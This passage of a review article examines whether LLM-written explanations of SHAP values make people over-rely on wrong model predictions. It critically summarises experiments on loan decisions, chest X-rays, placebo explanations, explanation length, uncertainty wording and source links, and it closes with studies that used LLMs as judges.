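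*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) did include a plot-only version, but tested it with just five laypeople and two doctors. Participants rated SHAP plots about liver disease in three forms: alone, with a text that ChatGPT wrote from a one-line request, and with a text written from a prompt that also described the features and the medical setting. The laypeople's average rating of how confident they felt that they had understood the model's reasoning rose from 1.6 for the plots alone to 3.0 with the simple text and 3.8 with the more detailed one. The doctors' ratings were 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0 respectively.

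These gains are much larger than those in the experiment by Truss and colleagues, but a group of five can produce an extreme average by chance, and with two doctors a single changed answer moves the average by half a point. The more detailed text also explained what each blood test measures and what a high level might mean. This medical information probably helped the laypeople, but it isn't information about the model. A reader who learns that a certain enzyme signals liver damage may feel that they understand the model's reasoning when they have only learned why it sounds sensible. Nobody tested whether this happened to the participants.

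Trust ratings can still correlate with professionals' decisions. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) had 63 surgeons and physicians decide on blood products for surgery before and after seeing a system's advice. They accepted the advice more when a clinical explanation accompanied the SHAP output than with SHAP output alone or no explanation, and those who gave higher trust ratings also tended to accept more of it. The SHAP-only condition makes this a closer comparison than the cardiologist survey, though the clinical explanations may not have come from an LLM.

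## Whether readers follow wrong predictions more often

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, surgeons and physicians accepted more advice when it came with a clinical explanation, but that is an improvement only if the additional advice they accepted was right. The experiments that measure how often people follow wrong predictions use dashboards, image heatmaps or highlighted words instead of standard SHAP plots.

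### Loan decisions with an LLM agent

He and colleagues had 306 people decide whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy, based on 11 features such as income, loan amount and credit history. Participants first decided alone. They then saw a model's prediction, which most groups received with explanations, and could change their answer. They earned a small bonus for each correct decision. The model was right about seven of the ten applicants, wrongly rejecting two and wrongly approving one. In a pilot without the model, people were right about 60% of the time on the same applicants, so the model was worth consulting.

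One group of 61 people saw only the predictions. A second group of 61 had a dashboard with five explanation methods on separate tabs, including SHAP values and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction. A third group of 62 reached the same five methods by clicking through a scripted chat. A fourth group of 61 used a version of that chat that also commented on the features each person had relied on in their first decision. The last group of 61 typed questions to an agent built on GPT-4, which picked a suitable method and described the result in its own words.

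The table gives each group's averages. RAIR is the share of useful corrections people accepted, and RSR is the share of correct first answers they kept when the model was wrong.

| Group | RAIR | RSR | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 76% | 70% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 86% | 85% | 65% |
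| Scripted chat | 0.60 | 0.23 | 90% | 87% | 67% |
| Scripted chat with comments | 0.52 | 0.26 | 85% | 85% | 64% |
| LLM agent | 0.48 | 0.11 | 87% | 93% | 63% |

The two columns on accepted predictions follow from figures that He and colleagues published for agreement with the model and for accuracy. Accepting a right prediction adds equally to both, so any difference between them comes from the three wrong predictions. The overreliance rate is therefore

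$$F = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{accuracy}}{0.3}\right)$$

For the LLM agent, agreement was 0.89 and accuracy was 0.63, which gives a rate of 0.93. Because the published averages are rounded, these rates could be off by up to two percentage points.

All four groups with explanations gave up significantly more correct answers than the group without them. This didn't necessarily make them less accurate overall. Someone who followed the model every time would have had an RSR of zero but got 70% of the loans right, which is better than any group managed. Dashboard users kept far fewer correct answers than people who saw only the predictions, but they also seem to have accepted more useful corrections, and they ended up about as accurate. RSR was significantly lower with the LLM agent than with the dashboard (0.11 versus 0.29), and RAIR didn't rise to make up for it. Accuracy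 did not differ significantly between the five groups (p = 0.059).

People were also poor at spotting the model's errors, with or without explanations. Without them, they accepted 70% of the wrong predictions and 76% of the right ones. The errors may have been hard to catch. The model was highly confident in two of its three wrong predictions, which suggests that those applicants resembled past borrowers with the opposite outcome.

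### How much of this was the LLM's writing

The dashboard's SHAP chart came with a short description, so the experiment compares charts and brief standard text with charts and a conversation. RSR was 0.29 with the dashboard, 0.23 when a scripted chat presented the same methods, and 0.11 when an LLM replaced the script. Neither change had a significant effect on its own. Only the two together had a clear effect, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the LLM's prose.

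Users could also ask the agent for its own opinion. Some of their 1,946 messages did so, for example "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" If the agent's answers usually matched the prediction it was explaining, users may have felt that two separate pieces of advice agreed. Readers can't ask a fixed text under a SHAP plot for a second opinion, although an LLM given a careless prompt could still include one.

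There are also statistical reasons for caution. He and colleagues preregistered the other four conditions, then added the LLM agent as a follow-up with separately recruited participants, so people weren't randomly assigned between the agent and the dashboard. Each person's RSR also depends on at most three loans, and someone who first got all three wrong had no correct answer to keep.

### More reliance without more confidence

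Users of the LLM agent followed wrong predictions more often than dashboard users, but they were not clearly more confident in their decisions. People's confidence generally rose after they saw the model's advice. Confidence was slightly higher on average in the three chat groups, but the differences between groups were not significant.

Their confidence also rose and then fell over the ten loans. He and colleagues suggest that these users began overconfident and then corrected themselves. Fatigue is another possible explanation, since the agent group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group.

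The agent's users were the worst at resisting wrong advice, but their trust ratings would not have revealed this. On every trust measure, they scored slightly higher than people without explanations and slightly lower than people with the dashboard or a scripted chat, and none of these differences was significant. Among individuals, those with higher trust scores kept somewhat fewer of their correct answers, as expected, but the correlations were weak, at around −0.2.

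Understanding the model did not protect people from its wrong predictions either, at least by the measure He and colleagues used. They asked participants which three features had mattered most to their decision and compared the answers with SHAP's ranking. The agent's users matched SHAP least well. Among all participants who had explanations, a closer match correlated with higher accuracy (0.33) but also with keeping fewer correct answers when the model's advice was wrong (−0.30). People who knew what the model relied on seem to have followed it more, whether it was right or wrong. But this may be because people who had decided to accept a prediction then adopted the model's reasons too.

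### Adding text to a picture, or replacing the picture

In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?* (Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues, 2026), participants identified dog breeds with help from an AI. Sometimes they saw only a Grad-CAM heatmap, which highlights the parts of a photo that most influenced the prediction, and sometimes they also read a written explanation by GPT-4o. With the written explanation, they were more confident and more likely to accept wrong predictions, but no more accurate overall.

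Confidence rose most when the model was right, which on its own would be a good sign, but readers could still accept more wrong predictions. Someone who sees only the heatmap might confidently reject a wrong breed, then accept it with some hesitation after reading a plausible paragraph. Their decision would get worse while their confidence barely changed, so average confidence for wrong predictions would understate the harm.

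This design is closer than the loan experiment to adding LLM text to a SHAP plot, but the task is quite different. People can compare the dog they see with breeds they know, whereas a loan officer can't see whether someone will repay. GPT-4o could also have added facts about ears and coats that no heatmap contains. The result is evidence that added text can increase overreliance, but only indirect evidence about text that restates SHAP values.

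A larger medical experiment found that it matters whether text explanations replace the visual explanation or appear alongside it. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) gave 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each, with a suggested finding, such as pneumonia, for every image. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Participants saw a quarter of the cases with the suggestion alone, a quarter with a heatmap, a quarter with a text explanation and a quarter with both. They said whether each finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present.

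Averaged over right and wrong advice, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four formats. When the advice was wrong, people were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with only the text than with only the heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. So accuracy fell when text replaced the heatmap, but not when text was added to it. Both differences had p-values below 0.05 before any adjustment for the number of comparisons, so neither is very secure.

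In this experiment, a model trained on radiology reports wrote the text from the X-ray and the suggested finding. The text didn't describe the heatmap, so the two gave people partly separate things to check. Text that only rewords SHAP values doesn't give readers a second source. They might spot errors in the text more easily with the plot beside it, but the text and the plot would support a wrong prediction equally well.

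Naiseh and colleagues found that text made participants accept more errors even with the heatmap still on the screen. The participants' skills could explain the different results, though neither experiment tested this directly. A doctor who knows where pneumonia shows up can see that a heatmap is highlighting the wrong part of the lung, while someone who can't tell two terrier breeds apart may not know which area the heatmap should highlight.

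The X-ray experiment also suggests that explanations are most dangerous when they support wrong advice with mostly correct information. Three radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct. When the advice was wrong but its explanation had a relatively high rating, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. In one such case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave a highly rated explanation. Texts about SHAP values often state correct facts too, even when the prediction is wrong. For example, an applicant may really have an overdrawn account and low savings, even though the model is wrong to reject the application.

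Participants in this study liked the text best, and on average they thought the model with the heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with the text, even though both used the same image classifier. This is rare direct evidence that the format of an explanation can change how accurate people think a model is, although it doesn't show which estimate was closer to the true accuracy of 70%. As in the loan experiment, participants followed more wrong advice without expressing more certainty about individual cases. They were no more likely to call a finding definite rather than possible when they had the text.

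Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found weaker evidence in the same direction in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 100 university students visual puzzles with a missing panel, and an AI that was wrong on four puzzles out of ten. Students who read an LLM's explanation correctly answered 16.2% of the puzzles the AI got wrong, the lowest rate of any format, including a heatmap. Students who saw the AI's probability for each answer got 37.5% of them right. But each format had only 20 students, and the differences were just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The text and the heatmap also explained two different AI models. And a student could reject the AI's answer and still pick another wrong one, so those who read the LLM's explanation did not necessarily follow the AI on the remaining 83.8% of the puzzles it got wrong.

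In a smaller study, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards, which separates the effects of the two. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but barely changed confidence. Seeing the explanation then raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, while accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. This result combines data for heatmaps and LLM text, so it fits the view that explanations of any kind make people more confident.

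### Readers who can check the reasoning

In another experiment by the same researchers, LLM text made people much better at catching errors. Eighty students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| What students saw | Right predictions accepted | Correct answer found when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
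| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With an LLM's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students with the LLM's text followed more of the AI's correct predictions and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

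An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of an explanation against the question and find where it goes wrong. Cohen and colleagues add that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem, while people solving a visual puzzle have to translate the words back into shapes. Readers can check much less in a SHAP text. A loan officer can confirm that an applicant has little in savings and that this lowered the predicted chance of approval, but can't determine from those facts whether the applicant would repay. The LSAT explanations also differ from SHAP texts because an LLM wrote them to argue for its own answers. The experiment didn't include a visual explanation, so it can't show whether text is better than a chart.

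Spitzer (2026) reports that physicians' diagnoses were also 7.2% more accurate when an LLM set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave its standard output without an explanation (p = 0.040). Accuracy was 9.7% higher with the step-by-step reasoning than with a list of alternative diagnoses, so it depends a good deal on what the text says. However, physicians have the training to question medical reasoning, and this comparison, like the LSAT one, had no chart.

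*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI help with diagnosing skin disease on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. With LLM explanations, lay people became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, while experienced physicians benefited in both cases. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, LLM text gave lay people their largest gain when the AI was right, about 13%. Similarly, Marusich and colleagues found that LLM text raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

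The physicians' resistance doesn't mean that the text helped them find errors. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary from MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, which suggests they weren't weighing the reasons.

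Xu and colleagues also found that both groups did worse on wrong advice when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own decision. This fits the results of Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos but not those of Spillner and colleagues. In the study by He and colleagues, everyone decided before seeing the prediction, so a bank that shows predictions from the start might see even more overreliance than that study found.

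### Whether a SHAP display is safer than no explanation

If text is riskier than a plot, it also matters whether a plot is riskier than a prediction with no explanation. The loan dashboard was riskier, but it offered five methods for people to explore. Yao's (2026) master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, tested SHAP alone. Participants judged whether short news items were true, then saw an AI's verdict. Some groups also saw the most influential words highlighted, based on SHAP values. When the AI was wrong, participants' final answers agreed with it about 61% of the time, with or without the highlights.

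So SHAP values alone may do little to encourage or prevent overreliance. However, highlighted words in a news item are much easier to take in than a waterfall plot, and Yao's study had only a modest number of wrong predictions. Readers switched to wrong advice less often when the highlights appeared one at a time, but the statistical evidence for any difference between the displays was limited. Yao didn't test LLM text, so the thesis provides a baseline for SHAP but no comparison with prose.

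### Results that would count against each view

Users of the LLM agent followed wrong predictions more often than dashboard users did, and they also matched SHAP's ranking less closely. The first result seems to count against the view that text earns trust by improving understanding, but the second suggests that the agent may not have improved their understanding. The evidence against that view would be stronger if text readers did better than plot readers on a comprehension test and still followed more wrong predictions.

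The LSAT result counts against the view that fluent text makes readers follow wrong predictions, because a fluent text helped people catch errors. Defenders of that view could reply, following Petty and Cacioppo, that people who are able to check an argument judge it on its merits. If so, fluent text should mislead only readers who can't or don't check it. An experiment could test this by showing the same SHAP text to experienced lenders and to newcomers. If newcomers who read the text accepted more right predictions than newcomers who saw the plot, but no more wrong ones, fluency would be a poor explanation.

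People accepted 85% of wrong predictions with the dashboard and 87% with the scripted chat, against 70% without explanations, which fits the view that format is secondary. In the X-ray experiment, text alone led to more errors than a heatmap. This is evidence against that view, although the text and heatmap also differed in content. The view also holds that visual explanations increase overreliance, and Yao's result casts doubt on that.

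Most of these experiments are too small to show that format is secondary, even if they find no significant difference between a plot and a text. Suppose that plot readers accept 50% of wrong predictions and text readers accept 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need almost 400 decisions about wrong predictions in each group, even if every decision came from a different person. The experiment by He and colleagues had 183 per group, and Cohen and colleagues' comparison of text and heatmaps had 80. Kayser and colleagues had about 500 per format, but these came from only 85 people, and several decisions by the same person provide less information than the same number from different people.

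## How the wording and length of the text affect readers

If fluent prose makes readers overconfident, changing the wording should change their confidence even when the facts stay the same. Researchers have tested this with texts ranging from one-line answers to deliberate propaganda, but none of the experiments below included a SHAP plot. The LLM-written texts in these experiments gave reasons for an answer, whereas a SHAP text describes how another model reached one. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about SHAP plots and the text written from them.

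### Persuasive wording

Marusich and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of real people from two datasets. It predicted whether someone earned more than $108,000 a year in one dataset and whether a student would pass a course in the other, and was right between 67% and 76% of the time. The 320 participants saw each description with GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or followed by one of three kinds of text. In their prompts, the researchers asked only for an explanation to produce the neutral text, and for "a persuasive style" and "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" to produce the other two. Each combination of dataset and text, including no text, had 40 participants, who made 20 decisions each.

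The neutral text about one student describes a record without failed classes as a sign of consistent work. The propaganda version describes the same student as "destined to pass the class" and calls any suggestion otherwise "a baseless attack". The three kinds of text had similar average lengths, so length probably doesn't explain any differences in how they affected readers.

Marusich and colleagues predicted that people would follow GPT-4o more often, and make worse decisions, the more persuasive the text was. Reliance varied with the text but did not rise steadily with its persuasiveness. It was significantly higher with neutral text than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase with mildly persuasive text was not significant, and propaganda had even less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. People who read the propaganda also took much longer to decide.

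Accuracy did not change detectably (p = 0.44), and neither did the relationship between people's confidence and their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests why the extra reliance didn't measurably improve accuracy. With text, people followed the model more often when it was wrong, and this increase was at least as large as the increase when it was right. If both rates rose by five percentage points and the model were right 70% of the time, accuracy would rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

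These results count against the idea that stronger rhetoric produces more reliance. But the neutral text was already fluent and well organised, so adding competent text may affect reliance more than any later change to its wording. That would also fit the view that explanations of any kind make people follow a model. The experiment had no group that saw a chart, so it can't separate the effect of competent text from the effect of having any explanation. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which may have limited their reliance, whereas a loan officer can wait years for that feedback.

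GPT-4o made its prediction first and then explained it without feature attributions, so nothing tied its reasons to what had produced the prediction. In one example, it predicted a high income for a manager who worked only 28 hours a week, and the neutral text explained away the short hours by suggesting that executives often receive bonuses and stock options. If a separate model had made this prediction and the short hours had a negative SHAP value, a faithful text would have to report that they lowered the predicted chance of a high income. SHAP texts may therefore be less one-sided than the ones in this experiment, at least when the LLM includes the contributions that count against the prediction.

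### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had participants read a question and an LLM's answer with an explanation, then state the probability that the answer was right. Researchers can compare these probabilities with the LLM's accuracy. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The two main experiments had 301 participants, who each judged 40 answers.

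In one of these experiments, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the LLM, and the short ones 24 to 34. The third kind had about nine words and gave only the answer and the LLM's confidence in it, with no reasons. People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those without reasons.

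Longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC of their confidence ratings was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The evidence favoured no difference between the two by about four to one. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue, as in Petty and Cacioppo's cigarette example.

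However, the longer explanations also contained more reasons, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. A reader who finds four reasons more convincing than one isn't necessarily careless, but the LLMs could produce extra reasons for wrong answers too, so the number of reasons was a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

The same is probably true of SHAP texts. For a loan model with 20 features, SHAP gives 20 contributions whether the prediction is right or wrong, and the tenth largest is often tiny. An LLM text that describes ten of them is longer and looks more thorough than one that describes three, but the reader may learn little more about the prediction. Readers can see how long a text is even if they only skim it, as most participants in the experiment by Truss and colleagues seem to have done.

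### Explanations without information

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but contains no relevant information. The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a university and asked to go first. Some heard no reason, some heard a real one, and some heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a copier. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

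| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script in which any reason is enough, and start to think about the reason only when the request would take them some effort. If this applies to AI, placebo explanations should work best on people making routine decisions.

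The evidence for this result is weak. Each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, combines the small and large favours and finds that the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. The post also cites 1985 experiments in which Folkes made somewhat different requests at copying machines and did not replicate the result. Langer and colleagues replied that "people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is a much weaker claim than saying that any reason will do.

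Eiband, Buschek, Krémer and colleagues tested placebo explanations in a lab study of a prototype app that recommended food. Placebo and real explanations led to similar levels of perceived trust. But the study had only 30 people in three groups, so it could have missed even a large difference.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment that tested whether people learn from explanations as well as whether they like them. The 189 participants practised choosing the age at which Americans should claim their Social Security pension to receive the most money. After each of ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the best age. One group saw nothing more, another also read a placebo explanation, and the third also read a useful explanation, both written by the researchers. For a single person who should wait until 70, the placebo stated that filing at 70 "produces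 the most benefits in the long run". The useful explanation stated that people with long lifespans should file later to increase their monthly payments. Participants then chose ages in ten new scenarios without help.

| Group | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.87 years |
| Placebo explanation | 3.05 years |
| Useful explanation | 2.52 years |

People who read useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who read placebo explanations (p = 0.0025). Placebo readers did about as well as people who read no explanation. Yet the two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

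Shymanski and colleagues' conclusion that people can be just as content with an empty explanation as with a useful one holds for only one of their three ratings, which averaged answers to statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent". On a rating of how much the explanations had helped, the useful texts scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09), but the data didn't show that the scores were equal either. People who had read empty explanations were also no more satisfied with the practice section than people who had read none.

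In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the same researchers found a similar pattern when they taught people chess tactics. A placebo explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", while a useful one was that the move attacked the king and a rook at once. Useful explanations led to better test scores than placebos (p = 0.02), but none of the three satisfaction ratings differed significantly between groups. Only 96 people answered the questionnaire, and the researchers excluded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles, mostly because they seemed incomplete or careless.

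The two studies show that satisfaction ratings can miss a real difference in what people learned, which is a problem for surveys in which readers only rate written explanations of SHAP values. The researchers couldn't measure overreliance because the advice in both studies was always right, and they didn't ask about trust or confidence in a prediction.

Other evidence suggests that people do notice poor explanations. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In the Eurovision experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who read baseless explanations followed the AI less often than people who read none. A poor explanation may raise trust only if it sounds relevant.

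A placebo explanation of a SHAP plot could be, "The model considered this applicant's income, savings and job history together to estimate the chance of approval." This sentence sounds relevant but is true of every applicant. If it raised readers' confidence as much as a text with the actual SHAP values, the values couldn't be the reason for the increase. Lukassen and colleagues ran a placebo test, but with LLMs instead of human readers.

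### Statements of uncertainty

Wording can also lower confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had the LLMs begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Across all three LLMs and all lengths combined, each step up in certainty clearly raised readers' confidence. Such phrases are useful only if the LLM expresses doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

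An LLM assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and much better than readers could. Readers never saw the probabilities, so Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the wording matched them. They kept only the ratings of texts that sounded unsure when the probability was low, somewhat sure when it was middling, or sure when it was high.

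| Measure | LLM | LLM's own probability | Readers, default text | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (ECE) | GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination (AUC) | GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With matched wording, readers' confidence was closer to the LLMs' actual accuracy, and they were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But this was a simulation, because no participant saw only matched texts. A reader who did might learn to take the phrases more seriously, or might stop noticing them. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high probabilities to get the best results from the same data, which overstates the method's benefit. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all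 the cut-offs they tried gives an ECE of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, both still better than with the default text.

The prompts for unsure texts asked the LLMs to explain why they were unsure, so those texts sometimes included different arguments. In another experiment with 81 people, the LLMs instead rewrote their default explanations in a more or less confident tone, and the arguments stayed largely the same. The improvements were similar, so this experiment is the best evidence here that wording alone can affect calibration.

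Better calibration did not lead to better decisions. Participants who saw multiple-choice questions also chose an answer themselves, and their choices were no more accurate with matched wording. They generally knew too little to improve on the LLM, and knowing that its answer was doubtful was not enough to identify which of the other three was correct. When they overruled the LLM, they were right 33% of the time, while its answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

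That problem doesn't arise with loans, which have only two outcomes. But following a prediction with a 55% chance of being right is still better than doing the opposite, unless one kind of error is worse or the officer has information the model lacks. Stating the uncertainty would help most by prompting the officer to look for more information.

SHAP texts could easily include such statements. A loan model often outputs a probability, so a program could have the LLM write that the model is unsure when the predicted chance of repayment is 52% and fairly sure when it is 95%. This wording would be only as reliable as the model's probabilities. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, matching the wording to the probabilities would have made the texts more assertive in the two cases where the model was confident but wrong.

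### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether giving readers something to check reduces overreliance. Their 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from Theta, a fictional LLM that was right half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants rated their confidence in their own final answer from 1 to 7.

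| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence when Theta was right | Confidence when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only Theta's answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Explanations made people accept more of both. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, as they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. But people who saw sources were more confident when Theta was wrong, even though they followed it less, presumably because some of them had overruled it and felt sure about doing so.

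The best type of response depends on how accurate the LLM is. When Theta was right half the time, people got 52.6% of the questions right with sources alone and 47.7% with an explanation alone. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted the same shares of its right and wrong answers, those figures would have been 69.2% and 72.1%. A bank with a very accurate model might therefore prefer the explanation, although its staff would catch fewer of the model's errors than with sources alone.

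Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and sources were available, people found the right answer 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't. But careful people may be more likely to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

For a SHAP text, the closest equivalent to a source link would be a link to the plot or the applicant's data. Readers could use either to spot an unfaithful text, such as GPT-4's claim that a tenant owned their home. But unlike a page of population figures, which can settle a question about Brazil, a SHAP plot can't show whether the applicant will repay. Records of whether similar borrowers repaid would be closer to an independent source.

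Kim and colleagues also found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7%, compared with 83.3% when the explanations were consistent; p = 0.002). One explanation stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. The contradictions arose by chance in only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and people might have found those three questions easier anyway. Still, several participants mentioned the Brazilian figures in their comments, so at least some readers considered more than the text's fluency.

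### Whether careful wording could keep the benefits

An explanation can improve comprehension without creating unwarranted confidence. In the Social Security experiment, one or two specific sentences helped people make better decisions later, but didn't make them more satisfied with the agent than empty sentences did. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, shorter explanations lowered confidence without any sign that people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A SHAP text that summarises the few largest contributions might therefore keep much of the benefit of longer stories, including the summary that seems to have helped story readers most in the survey by Martens and colleagues.

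A neutral tone is probably not enough to prevent overreliance. Neutral text produced the clearest rise in reliance in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, perhaps because it still listed reasons to agree. SHAP values also show which features pushed against the prediction, so an LLM could make the list less one-sided by giving those features the same prominence as the ones that supported it. None of these experiments tested that, and readers might also trust a balanced text more because it looks fair.

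It may also help if the text describes only the model's calculation and doesn't argue that the applicant is a risk, because readers easily confuse the two. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them took its supporting arguments as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answer.

Careful wording could probably remove some of the confidence that comes from a text's length and from a tone of false certainty. It is much less likely to help readers spot a wrong prediction that the model is sure of, because neither the SHAP values nor the model's probability would reveal the error. Researchers could test the effects of wording by showing people the same SHAP plot with a long or short text, with or without a statement of the model's uncertainty, and showing another group only the plot and the same probability. They would then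 need to test what people understood and ask them how likely each prediction was to be right. Careful wording would have succeeded if its readers understood the model better than the group without a text and were no more confident in the wrong predictions.

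## Experiments with language models in place of human readers

Lukassen and colleagues ran five experiments that come closer in design to directly testing this question than any of the experiments with people. They gave LLM readers SHAP values with or without text written by an LLM, and recorded how confident the readers were and whether they were right. The readers got the SHAP values as a list of numbers instead of a plot. The experiments therefore show how text changes an LLM's answers, but not whether people would respond in the same way.

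### One household, 60 weeks and two LLMs

The forecasts covered a French household's electricity use in 60 weeks between September 2009 and November 2010. The forecasting model used the household's consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a text about every forecast, using a method that had scored highly for text quality in an earlier study by the same group. The same two LLMs then acted as readers, or "judges". They were instructed to take the role of readers with a limited background in machine learning and statistics, work through the evidence step by step and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They made 2,730 judgments.

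| Task | Right, no text | Right, with text | Confidence, no text | Confidence, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| Same task, run again | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Same task, text about another week | 45.0% | 45.8% | 3.81 | 3.90 |
| Predict the effect of changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Estimate the error after studying examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
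| Recognise normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Recognise corrupted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

In almost all of these comparisons, the judges saw the model's typical errors on past weeks whether or not they also saw the text. This avoids a problem in the experiment by Truss and colleagues, where some texts contained performance results that the plots lacked.

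The confidence ratings are about the judge's own answer, so higher ratings don't necessarily mean more faith in the forecast.

### Estimating the error

In the first experiment, the judges had to say whether a forecast was off by less than 5%, by 5 to 15%, by 15 to 30%, or by more. With only the forecast and the model's inputs, they were right 35.8% of the time and their confidence averaged 3.33. Adding the SHAP values and the model's typical errors raised accuracy to 41.7% and confidence by 0.48 points, to 3.81. Adding the text as well lowered accuracy to 39.2% and raised confidence by 0.11 points, to 3.92, but neither change was significant.

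Lukassen and colleagues call the increase in confidence overconfidence because the average confidence rating for wrong answers rose from 3.46 to 3.90. The 3.46 comes from judges who had seen neither the SHAP values nor the typical errors. Among judges who had seen both but no text, the average was already 3.83.

The researchers counted responses with no readable confidence rating as wrong. These made up 38 of the 240 judgments with text and 13 of the 120 without. If we leave them out, accuracy was 46.5% with text and 46.7% without, so the small drop in the table almost disappears.

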